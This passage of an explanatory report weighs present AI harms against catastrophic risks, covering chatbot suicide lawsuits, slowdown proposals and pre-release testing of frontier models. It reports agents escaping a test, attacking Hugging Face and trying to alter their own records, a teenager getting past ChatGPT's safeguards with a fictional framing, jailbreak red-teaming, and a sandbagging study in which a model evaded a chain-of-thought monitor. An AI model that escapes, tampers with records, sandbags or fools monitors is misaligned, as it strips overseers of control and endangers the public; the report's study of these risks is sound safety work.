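OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that Adam had broken its terms of service, which forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm, and that he was under 18 and had no parental consent. It said that ChatGPT had pointed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, that he had bypassed its safeguards by claiming he was creating a fictional character, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. OpenAI also accused the family of quoting selectively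 from his conversations. It submitted fuller logs under seal, so outsiders can't compare the two accounts.

These are all claims by the parties to a lawsuit, not findings by a court. Both sides' figures could be accurate. If a company tests a chatbot one reply at a time, every referral to a crisis line counts as a success, even if the conversation as a whole is becoming more dangerous. OpenAI's defence also blames "unforeseeable use", among other kinds of misuse. However a court rules on that defence, a company that bans a use in its terms has foreseen it and should treat it as a hazard in its risk assessment.

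Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025. Orlins reports that four concern suicides and three concern delusions that allegedly led to psychiatric hospital care. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes another, brought by a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three further suits against OpenAI in October 2026.

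One lawsuit against OpenAI concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life in March 2026 and that nobody alerted them in the 23 days before he died. They want OpenAI to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until an independent body has verified that it is safe.

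OpenAI had made changes by then, but if the Habib family's allegations are true, those changes were not enough. Thubron reports that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, though it relaxed other restrictions on mental health a month later. The parental controls it introduced in September 2025 help only if a parent links an account to the child's. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, faced a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old and ended open-ended chats for under-18s that November.

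Regulators had also begun to act. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, enforce age limits and make money from users' attention. The orders were part of an industry study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

California passed a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, the following month. Since January 2026 it has required operators to publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, to tell users that they are talking to software if they might think otherwise, and to remind known minors every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. The law exempts bots that only provide customer service, so it would not apply to the boiler company. Its main weakness is that it sets no standard for how often the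 procedure has to work.

Research suggests that the problem extends beyond the few tragic cases that have reached the courts, but it doesn't show how far. Stanford HAI describes a test of four models with 368 prompts about companionship. The models encouraged attachment, for example by acting human or agreeing when they shouldn't, more often than they set boundaries. Another study, of over 35,000 conversation excerpts shared online by users of the companion app Replika, found six kinds of harm, from verbal abuse to encouragement of self-harm. People probably share their strangest conversations, so the study can't show how common these harms are. Stanford HAI notes that most AI safety frameworks don't cover harms that arise from a continuing relationship with a chatbot.

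### What companies can fix now

Companies can often act quickly when they control the cause of a harm. In July 2025 xAI loosened the filters on its chatbot Grok, which soon produced antisemitic and violent posts and praised Hitler. The company removed the posts and temporarily suspended Grok's text replies.

Other harms are harder for a business to fix because outsiders cause them. After the American retailer Joann filed for bankruptcy in January 2025, fraudsters built copies of its website to steal customers' card details. Stanford HAI reports that AI tools can now clone a site in minutes. Joann could do little except warn customers and tell them to dispute fraudulent charges.

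Some fixes also make something else worse. Stanford HAI cites recent studies in which training a model to protect privacy made it less fair, and training it for safety made it less accurate. Buyers also can't easily compare how well developers handle problems such as bias and misuse. Almost every developer reports scores for general ability, but of seven well-known models, only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came with results on more than two of the shared tests for these problems. Developers also run private tests, but outsiders can't easily compare the results.

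The claim that companies can fix present harms now is therefore too simple, but it is partly right. OpenAI knows how to stop a conversation with a child, while nobody knows which safeguards would control an AI far more capable than people.

### Whether talk of catastrophe serves AI companies

Critics suggest that warnings of extinction could help the companies that issue them. The warnings make the product sound powerful. They also shift blame from builders to machines, which is why the DAIR authors insist on holding the builders accountable. And they may draw regulators' attention to systems that don't exist yet. An essay in Scientific American accused company laboratories of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to do this. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the existential-risk thesis an ideological distraction from surveillance and the concentration of computing power, and argues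 that a financial bubble has inflated it.

This argument is weakest when it dismisses warnings about advanced AI as marketing. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that the warnings of September 2026 prompted politicians to call for hearings and pauses just as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, so they would have been very bad marketing. Salvaggio, who finds the evidence for superintelligence flimsy, still says the people who worry about it are well-meaning and not a community of "cynics and frauds".

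Lennard's version is harder to answer because she argues only that the talk is useful to the executives, without claiming to know what they believe. But a warning can benefit the person who gives it and still be true, as when someone who sells burglar alarms says there have been break-ins nearby. A developer that wanted no limits on training could also benefit if people thought catastrophe was a fantasy. Lennard's argument also depends on whether the warnings take attention away from present harms, since companies could work on both.

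### What a company would do before release

Suppose a company plans to offer a homework chatbot to teenagers. Most frontier safety frameworks would barely cover it, because it would probably fall far below any capability threshold. Someone who puts present harms first would start by asking teenagers, parents and counsellors what could go wrong, and let them propose tests. They might point out that the dangerous conversations happen at two in the morning and continue for weeks, so a test of single questions would miss them.

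The company would then set pass marks before seeing any results, so that nobody could adjust them to suit the launch date. It might run 600 long simulated conversations with a distressed user and require that the chatbot never encourage self-harm. If the chatbot passed all 600, the company could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about 0.5%. But with 20,000 such conversations a month, that rate would allow up to 100 failures a month. A pass would therefore justify a small launch with trained staff on call, but not a large launch without them.

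Discrimination tests also need pass marks, and choosing what to measure can be harder than running the test. In an invented example, a lender tries out a model on 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 600 people in each group would repay a loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 600 | 600 |
| Approved applicants who would repay | 540 | 450 |
| Good borrowers wrongly refused | 60 | 150 |

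The lender's model approves both groups at the same rate, so it passes a test of equal approval rates. But it refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 25% in group B. Stanford HAI warns that a fairness measure suited to hiring may not suit medical diagnosis, so no single measure will work for every product. The lender has to choose one and justify that choice, preferably to people from group B.

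The company would also need a way for people to complain and get a remedy. Stanford HAI gives the example of an employer that tells applicants it uses AI, has a person review every rejection, explains the main reasons and lets applicants ask for a correction. A senior person should be responsible for complaints and have the power to suspend the product, or the company will collect evidence of harm without acting on it.

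### Why past harms may not warn of the first catastrophe

A company could do all this well and still miss a disaster that has never happened before. Price and Connelly illustrate the danger with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after its launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that its seals could fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100.

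The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so the record was only weak evidence against them. Price and Connelly conclude that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. For an AI that threatened the whole species, they suggest a limit of about one in 10 million, based on a rough estimate of serious accidents per commercial flight. They don't ask anyone to neglect present harms, and they find it absurd to assume that people can worry about only one kind of risk.

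Those who put present harms first can reply that good safety work has never relied only on past accidents. Khlaaf points to the established field of risk assessment, whose methods include working out how a system could fail before it does. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and that useful measures are readily available. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* adds that AI could kill millions without being superintelligent, for instance through a fault in an automated nuclear weapon. On this view, work on today's flawed systems also reduces the risk of catastrophe. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, take the risk of extinction seriously and still think solving current problems could help prevent it.

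The Hugging Face attack partly supports this reply. Boyan Milanov, a scientist at the AI Now Institute, blames AI companies for failing to use standard cybersecurity measures. Adam Raine's parents similarly allege that OpenAI's software raised alarms that nobody acted on. A company that learned to respond to alarms about a distressed teenager would probably respond better to alarms about an escaping agent.

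The reply is much weaker for biological weapons. A complaints line or fairness test would not reveal that a model can help a novice make one, and the first recorded incident could be a catastrophe. A company that puts present harms first would still need a few people to look for dangers that no customer has complained about.

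## The case for putting severe future risks first

People who put severe future risks first worry mainly about disasters that a complaints line would not warn of. They want companies to prioritize preventing a catastrophe, even though AI has never caused one, because one could do more damage than all earlier AI harms combined and might be impossible to undo. Few of them deny that present harms matter. They disagree among themselves mostly about whether developers should slow down or stop.

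### From a one-sentence warning to calls for a slowdown

The best-known statement of this position is a single sentence from May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that no Meta executives had signed. The sentence gave no probability, date or instructions, so a company could endorse it without changing anything.

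In July 2026, the signatories of a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They did not ask anyone to use those tools yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. Willison (2026) gives the total as 1,324, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. OpenAI's own statement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future".

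In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) found three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that full automation would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to address those risks. Someone who doubts the first claim could still accept the other two, but would feel less urgency.

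In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower improvement in AI models, though not a halt to training, and for outside evaluators inside the companies. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

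Later that month Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and 18 others published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI speeding up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. The paper warns that dangerous abilities could arrive faster than society can adapt, that people could lose control of AI, and that one company or state could gain an overwhelming advantage. It asks governments to require reports on how far companies have automated their research, and to prepare ways of limiting its pace. The company scientists signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report.

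### Slow down or stop

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that governments should agree to stop AI development, not just slow it. They argue that because developers grow AI systems through training, they cannot choose exactly what those systems will want. They expect an AI far more capable than people to pursue its own aims, and they think people would not get a second attempt at making it safe. They conclude that no company can manage this risk, however careful it is. If they are right, a frontier developer can't meet its responsibilities by writing a better safety case.

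Amodei disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how much developers can learn from weaker systems. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong and how to prevent it, while they expect those lessons to fail once an AI can resist correction. Amodei has also objected that arguments like theirs contain a hidden assumption that an AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. A reader commenting on *On the Adolescence of Technology* replied that they argue for this conclusion at length. The Hugging Face attack gives some support to both views. The agents pursued a test score with alarming persistence, but OpenAI contained them and studied what had happened.

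In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, development would resume as slowly as it could without China taking the lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead would last.

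In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first and believes careful companies can build it safely. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones.

Lifland calculates that this rule, if it began in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up. These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest a gap in Amodei's plan, since he wrote in September that "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk.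 Under his proposal, a regulator would have the power to lengthen the waiting period.

### Size, irreversibility and lead time

One argument for putting severe future risks first is the number of people they could kill. About eight billion people are alive, so a one in 1,000 chance of human extinction is equivalent, on average, to eight million deaths. Some people would also count the future generations who would never be born, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

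Irreversibility matters because companies usually improve safety by learning from mistakes. A bank can refund a wrong transfer and then fix the agent that made it. If AI systems spread beyond their developer's computers and kept operating there, people might be unable to apply what they learned. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential AI safety paper with Amodei in 2016, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and become safe. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported.

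Delaying AI can also do irreversible harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a slowdown could postpone other cures. Supporters of a slowdown have to accept this harm, but they can answer that extinction would be worse because it would leave no one to save, whereas a late cure still saves everyone who falls ill afterwards.

A third argument, from Chan and colleagues, is that companies shouldn't wait for clearer evidence because many safeguards take years to build. AI could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, deliver and administer a vaccine. Political institutions are also slow to pass laws, as Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Company staff who hand most research to AI may also gradually lose the expertise they need to find its faults.

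An intelligence explosion would leave even less time. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI can do research at expert level, one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, whereas developers today employ thousands. These AI researchers would build better systems, which would do research even faster.

Whether progress then accelerates depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, and progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, progress stays steady, and above 1 it accelerates. Historical data from three areas of AI research suggest values between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed that high after full automation and nothing else intervened, AI would progress ten times as fast within about 18 months. At that speed, a law that took another 18 months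 to pass would come into force after 15 years' worth of progress at today's pace.

However, the estimate relies on limited data and simple models. Companies also need computing power to test new ideas, and a large training run can take three months or more. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, better software alone could not cause an explosion. Chan and colleagues say nobody yet has the data to settle this.

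### Why a company may rank the risks differently

A hypothetical example shows why companies might neglect a catastrophe even if they understood the risk perfectly. Suppose an AI company's products cause frequent harms, such as bad advice and wrong payments, that are certain to cost $100 million a year. The products could also cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. If the chance of that catastrophe is 0.1% a year, its expected cost is $1 billion a year, ten times the cost of the frequent harms. If the chance is 0.01%, the two costs are equal.

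Suppose the company pays for all the frequent harms but has only $50 billion to lose. A catastrophe would bankrupt it, and other people would bear the remaining $950 billion in losses.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to society | Expected loss to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $100 million | $5 million |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $50 million |
| 0.2% | $2 billion | $100 million |

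If the annual chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, the company expects to lose $50 million a year from a catastrophe and $100 million from frequent harms, so it deals with the frequent harms first. Society would put the catastrophe first if the chance were above 0.01%. The company would do so only above 0.2%, a threshold 20 times higher.

The difference also affects what the company will spend. For example, a safeguard might cost $200 million a year and halve the annual chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%. It would save society an expected $500 million a year but the company only $25 million, so a company that looked only at its own losses would not buy it. Its managers would probably never regret the decision, because at 0.1% a year there is a 98% chance of getting through 20 years without a catastrophe.

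This is a reason not to leave the choice entirely to companies, even honest and well-informed ones. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to be liable for what their AI agents do, which would help with ordinary harms. But a court can't collect $1 trillion from a company that has $50 billion, so for the largest risks, someone who counts everyone's losses has to set requirements before the harm happens. Amodei and Lifland agree that governments should be able to block dangerous training as well as releases. Lifland expects "many huge problems" with this but still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse this power, for example by slowing every developer except one it favoured.

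The example leaves out that executives would suffer in a catastrophe too and that many care about more than money, both of which could make companies more careful. The example also assumes that the company pays for every frequent harm. If most victims never noticed the harm and the company paid only $10 million a year, it would rank the catastrophe first but have too little reason to prevent either. Companies can therefore neglect present harms for the same reason they neglect severe ones, which is that other people bear the losses.

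### How soon holders of this view expect trouble

The AI Futures Project's changing forecasts show how uncertain the timing of superintelligence is. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027 and, in one ending, destroys humanity. By the end of the year the group had pushed its forecast for superintelligence out to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

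The forecast dates then moved earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's middle estimate moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened the group's forecasts slightly and admitted that their original method had "huge weaknesses". By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers.

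These milestones differ, so the dates can't be compared exactly, but the group clearly changed its mind twice within a year. The November forecast rests mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to three times as fast. In August, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of such a large speed-up from AI by November was less than 4%. That low probability makes the new evidence important if METR is right, but it is also a reason to doubt the group's models.

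Other people who take severe risks seriously are more cautious about dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. At a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, experts disagreed about whether automated research would lead to rapid acceleration at all. Some saw automated research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

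"Long-term" is therefore a misleading name for the risks many holders of this view expect. The botnet Amodei describes could appear before a company finishes its next annual budget, and a three-year contract with an AI supplier would end after several of the predicted dates. Mowshowitz advises against any plan that works only if the crucial events happen in 2027, or only if they don't. A company could follow that advice by starting on the safeguards that take longest to build, while keeping enough money and staff to continue if the danger comes later.

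### Numbers that nobody can check

Critics object that nobody can measure the probability of an event that has never happened. An Anthropic researcher who resigned in September thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Spread evenly over the decade, that is about 1% a year, or 100 times the probability at which the two risks in the example are equal. Another expert could say 0.001% a year, which would reverse the ranking, and no experiment could show which estimate was right.

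Supporters can reply that putting frequent harms first also depends on a probability no one can measure. In the example, anyone who does so on grounds of expected cost must believe that the chance of catastrophe is below one in 10,000 a year. This is a fair reply, but multiplying a guessed probability by $1 trillion makes almost any imaginable disaster look urgent, so supporters also need evidence that the route to disaster is plausible. They have some for the early steps, because OpenAI's agents escaped, coordinated an attack and tried to alter their own records, but they have none for a permanent takeover.

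Amodei argues that the probability of an AI disaster depends on what developers and governments do, rather than being fixed. A company therefore benefits more from knowing which steps towards disaster it can block than from knowing the overall probability. For example, it can count how often a model tries to escape during testing and see whether a new safeguard reduces that number.

### Who gains from the warnings

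The suspicion that AI companies issue warnings to sound powerful also has some support among those who put severe future risks first. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* advises readers to treat insiders' predictions with caution because companies have an incentive to create hype.

A more serious suspicion is that a slowdown would protect the leading companies. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance.

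But a commercial motive can't explain the whole position. Only four of the 22 people who wrote the September paper list OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft as an affiliation, and Lifland wants a far stricter slowdown than Amodei does. The objection applies more strongly to the evidence than to the motives, because the paper's figures on how much research AI now does come largely from the developers. Chan and colleagues recommend standard reports that outside auditors could check, which would help critics as much as supporters.

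### Sceptics of rapid progress

Other critics doubt that AI will become capable enough to cause such a catastrophe soon. The Independent reported that Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, called the story in *AI 2027* "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Yann LeCun, often called a "godfather" of AI along with Hinton and Bengio, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* noted that he took no part in the September paper.

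Some people who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously also have doubts about it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) examined the mathematics and found that growth that would in theory become infinitely fast by a certain date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. He also found that growth could be faster than exponential without ever reaching that point. The pace depends heavily on how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes, which is one reason a waiting period between models might work.

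If LeCun is right about language models, an intelligence explosion based on them is unlikely, and a company that slowed its research to prevent one would lose time for little benefit. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed hacking skill and a way out of their test, not human-level intelligence in every field. Doubts about superintelligence therefore weaken the case for slowing research much more than the case for isolating dangerous tests.

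## How models are tested before release, and what the tests can show

A developer must decide whether each model is safe enough to release. Most of the evidence comes from tests, which are much better at finding a danger than at showing that none exists. One successful break-in to a well-protected computer proves that a model can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with more time, better tools or clearer instructions.

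### What experts wanted in 2023 and what developers do now

In 2023 Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about what leading developers should do. Almost all (98%) agreed that developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits, red-team their models and restrict how people use them. The survey recorded experts' opinions rather than companies' practices, and people who answer such a survey probably care about safety more than most.

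By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic took some version of nearly all these steps. Automated tests, red teaming, safeguards and a published system card are now routine for their major models. Serious attempts to draw out everything a model can do are less common across the industry. Only seven of the twelve policies that METR compared included them. Outsiders often test the most capable models before release, but they spend only a few days on whatever the developer chooses to show them, which is too limited to call an audit. Controlled experiments on whether a model helps real people do something dangerous are the rarest step.

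### Threat models and automated tests

The threat model determines which tests are worth running. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three disasters that an attacker might cause by hacking: a program that spreads by itself through widely used software, sabotage of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each, OpenAI asked whether Astra would reduce the skill, time or money an attacker needed. It also considered attacks that Astra might start without being asked. For biological weapons, OpenAI wrote three detailed scenarios with different pathogens and attackers, and shared them only with selected outsiders because the scenarios could help a real attacker.

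Automated tests are easy to repeat and compare, but the scores can mislead. ExploitBench, a hacking test, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model earns points as it gets closer to taking control of the program. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the assigned flaw, so it recalled and used a different one. OpenAI then built a test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

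A model's score on a biology test can depend on how refusals are counted. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge someone would need to make a biological weapon. The most common answers from experts were right 80% of the time, and OpenAI uses that figure as a warning level. Astra scored 63%. But OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous questions, and someone who got round the refusals might get correct answers. When OpenAI counted Astra's 16 refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI took this more cautious reading, under which Astra exceeded three of the four warning levels for helping novices, and so treated it as High for biological and chemical weapons.

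### Drawing out a model's full ability

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do, because an attacker might have better tools or more patience than the testers. Developers try to measure the model's full ability through elicitation, which means giving it the instructions, tools and time it needs to perform at its best. For some biology tests, OpenAI also uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual refusals.

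OpenAI's most demanding test of Astra shows that a result can depend on how long the test runs. Experts told the model to find unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and use them to take control of the computer. Astra had the browser's source code, access to the web and up to 64 helper agents. The experts could intervene for safety but could not suggest ideas, because they wanted to know what Astra could do on its own. It succeeded after 29 hours, so the experts would have recorded a failure if they had stopped after a day. They then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version and asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours.

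Elicitation also depends on the model trying to do well. A model could make itself look harmless by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's researchers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second model monitored Astra's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering, for signs of cheating. When the researchers also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitor caught nearly all such answers. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it would sandbag by choice. But OpenAI concluded that if Astra did, the company would "likely be unable to catch it reliably". Low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities are therefore less reassuring, though high scores are still just as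 strong a reason for concern.

### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. At that point OpenAI had a few days of internal results and the opinions of experts. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level. It based this on the ExploitBench score, the newer test and, above all, the expert-led attacks on the browser and on a well-protected operating system. In the operating system attack, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

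Irregular, a private security company, obtained more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious flaws in browsers, phones and a cloud database. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI described only one browser and one operating system. A model can also reach the threshold by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction, and this criterion fits the evidence better.

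OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to argue for a lower rating, which would have required fewer safeguards. Its choice of the stricter Critical rating counts in favour of its process, although a lower one would have been hard to defend so soon after the attack on Hugging Face. After that rating, the question changed from what Astra could do to whether its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI still released the model, on 3 September.

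### Claude Opus 5.5 and the problem of negative findings

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. The company judged that the model had reached CB-1, its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, the upper threshold for help to expert teams. The judgement about CB-2 is harder to support than OpenAI's finding about hacking. OpenAI could let Astra attack a browser in a laboratory and then report the flaws to its maintainers. Nobody can ask a team to develop a pandemic virus to see whether a model helps, so any evidence about CB-2 has to be indirect.

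OpenAI faced the same difficulty when it decided that Astra was not Critical for biology. In one test, Astra had to predict how well three newly found bat coronaviruses would enter cells by attaching to each of 35 mammalian versions of a protein. Researchers had already done the experiments with harmless stand-ins but had not published the results, so Astra couldn't have memorised them. Its best score was 0.45, below OpenAI's warning level of 0.75. Astra also fell short on the other three tests of this kind. But OpenAI admitted that the warning levels, which it based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, were difficult to choose. It also retired an older test in which some versions of the model had worked out from a label in the software that only one answer was correct. A finding of "not Critical" therefore means that the model did poorly on tasks that experts hope resemble the dangerous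 ones.

Developers can also reach a negative finding by comparing a new model with an old one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, says that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and showed no new properties that worried Anthropic. Anthropic had judged that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, meaning the risk that the model itself would act harmfully. Relying on the earlier judgment is a sensible way to save effort, but any mistake in it carries over to the new model. By September, in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of accidents during hacking tests, which had revealed model behavior that the planned measurements had not.

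### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to test whether a model helps people is to give it to some and not others. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices in a biology laboratory to work with or without AI models from mid-2025. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

These percentages represent about four people with a model and five without. If one more person with a model had finished, the groups would have been level, so the result doesn't show that the models made people less likely to finish, or that they made no difference. A later analysis of the separate tasks, which many more people completed, estimated that a person with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as a person without one. The 95% interval ran from roughly 0.7 to 2.6. This range includes 1, which would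 mean no effect, so the models may not have helped at all.

A modest gain on each task could still matter over a whole project. Suppose a project has five steps and a novice has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. If a model raises the chance at each step to 70%, or 1.4 times as high, the chance of finishing becomes 17%. The trial is evidence against an effect that large, because about 13 people with models would have been expected to finish, and only four did. But the trial was too small to detect a more moderate effect. Researchers would need about 640 participants, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

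For a company releasing a model in 2026, the trial is mainly useful as a baseline and as a warning against inferring lab skill from exam scores. Astra scored 56% on written virology problems on which 36 experts averaged 22%, but a person who receives good advice may still contaminate the sample. The trial can't show that Astra is harmless, because developers have released several stronger generations of models since mid-2025. No comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have come out. OpenAI acknowledges that more laboratory studies might change its classification of Astra as High.

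### Testing the safeguards

A developer that accepts its model would be dangerous without safeguards has to test how well they work. Red teams look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private companies then attacked the model with its other safeguards in place. OpenAI showed them which safeguard had blocked each attempt, which an ordinary attacker wouldn't know. The testers found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, but OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then tried to block.

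SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, also tested the biology safeguards and reported lower scores than OpenAI did. It found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, a clear improvement on 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own test had given Astra 99.8% on the most severe biological requests and 97% on those that could serve good or bad purposes. The two tests use different questions and rules, so both results could be accurate, but a customer who saw only OpenAI's figures would still have too much confidence in the safeguards. The safeguards also led Astra to refuse more harmless requests. It accepted 95.3% of them in SecureBio's test, down from 99%.

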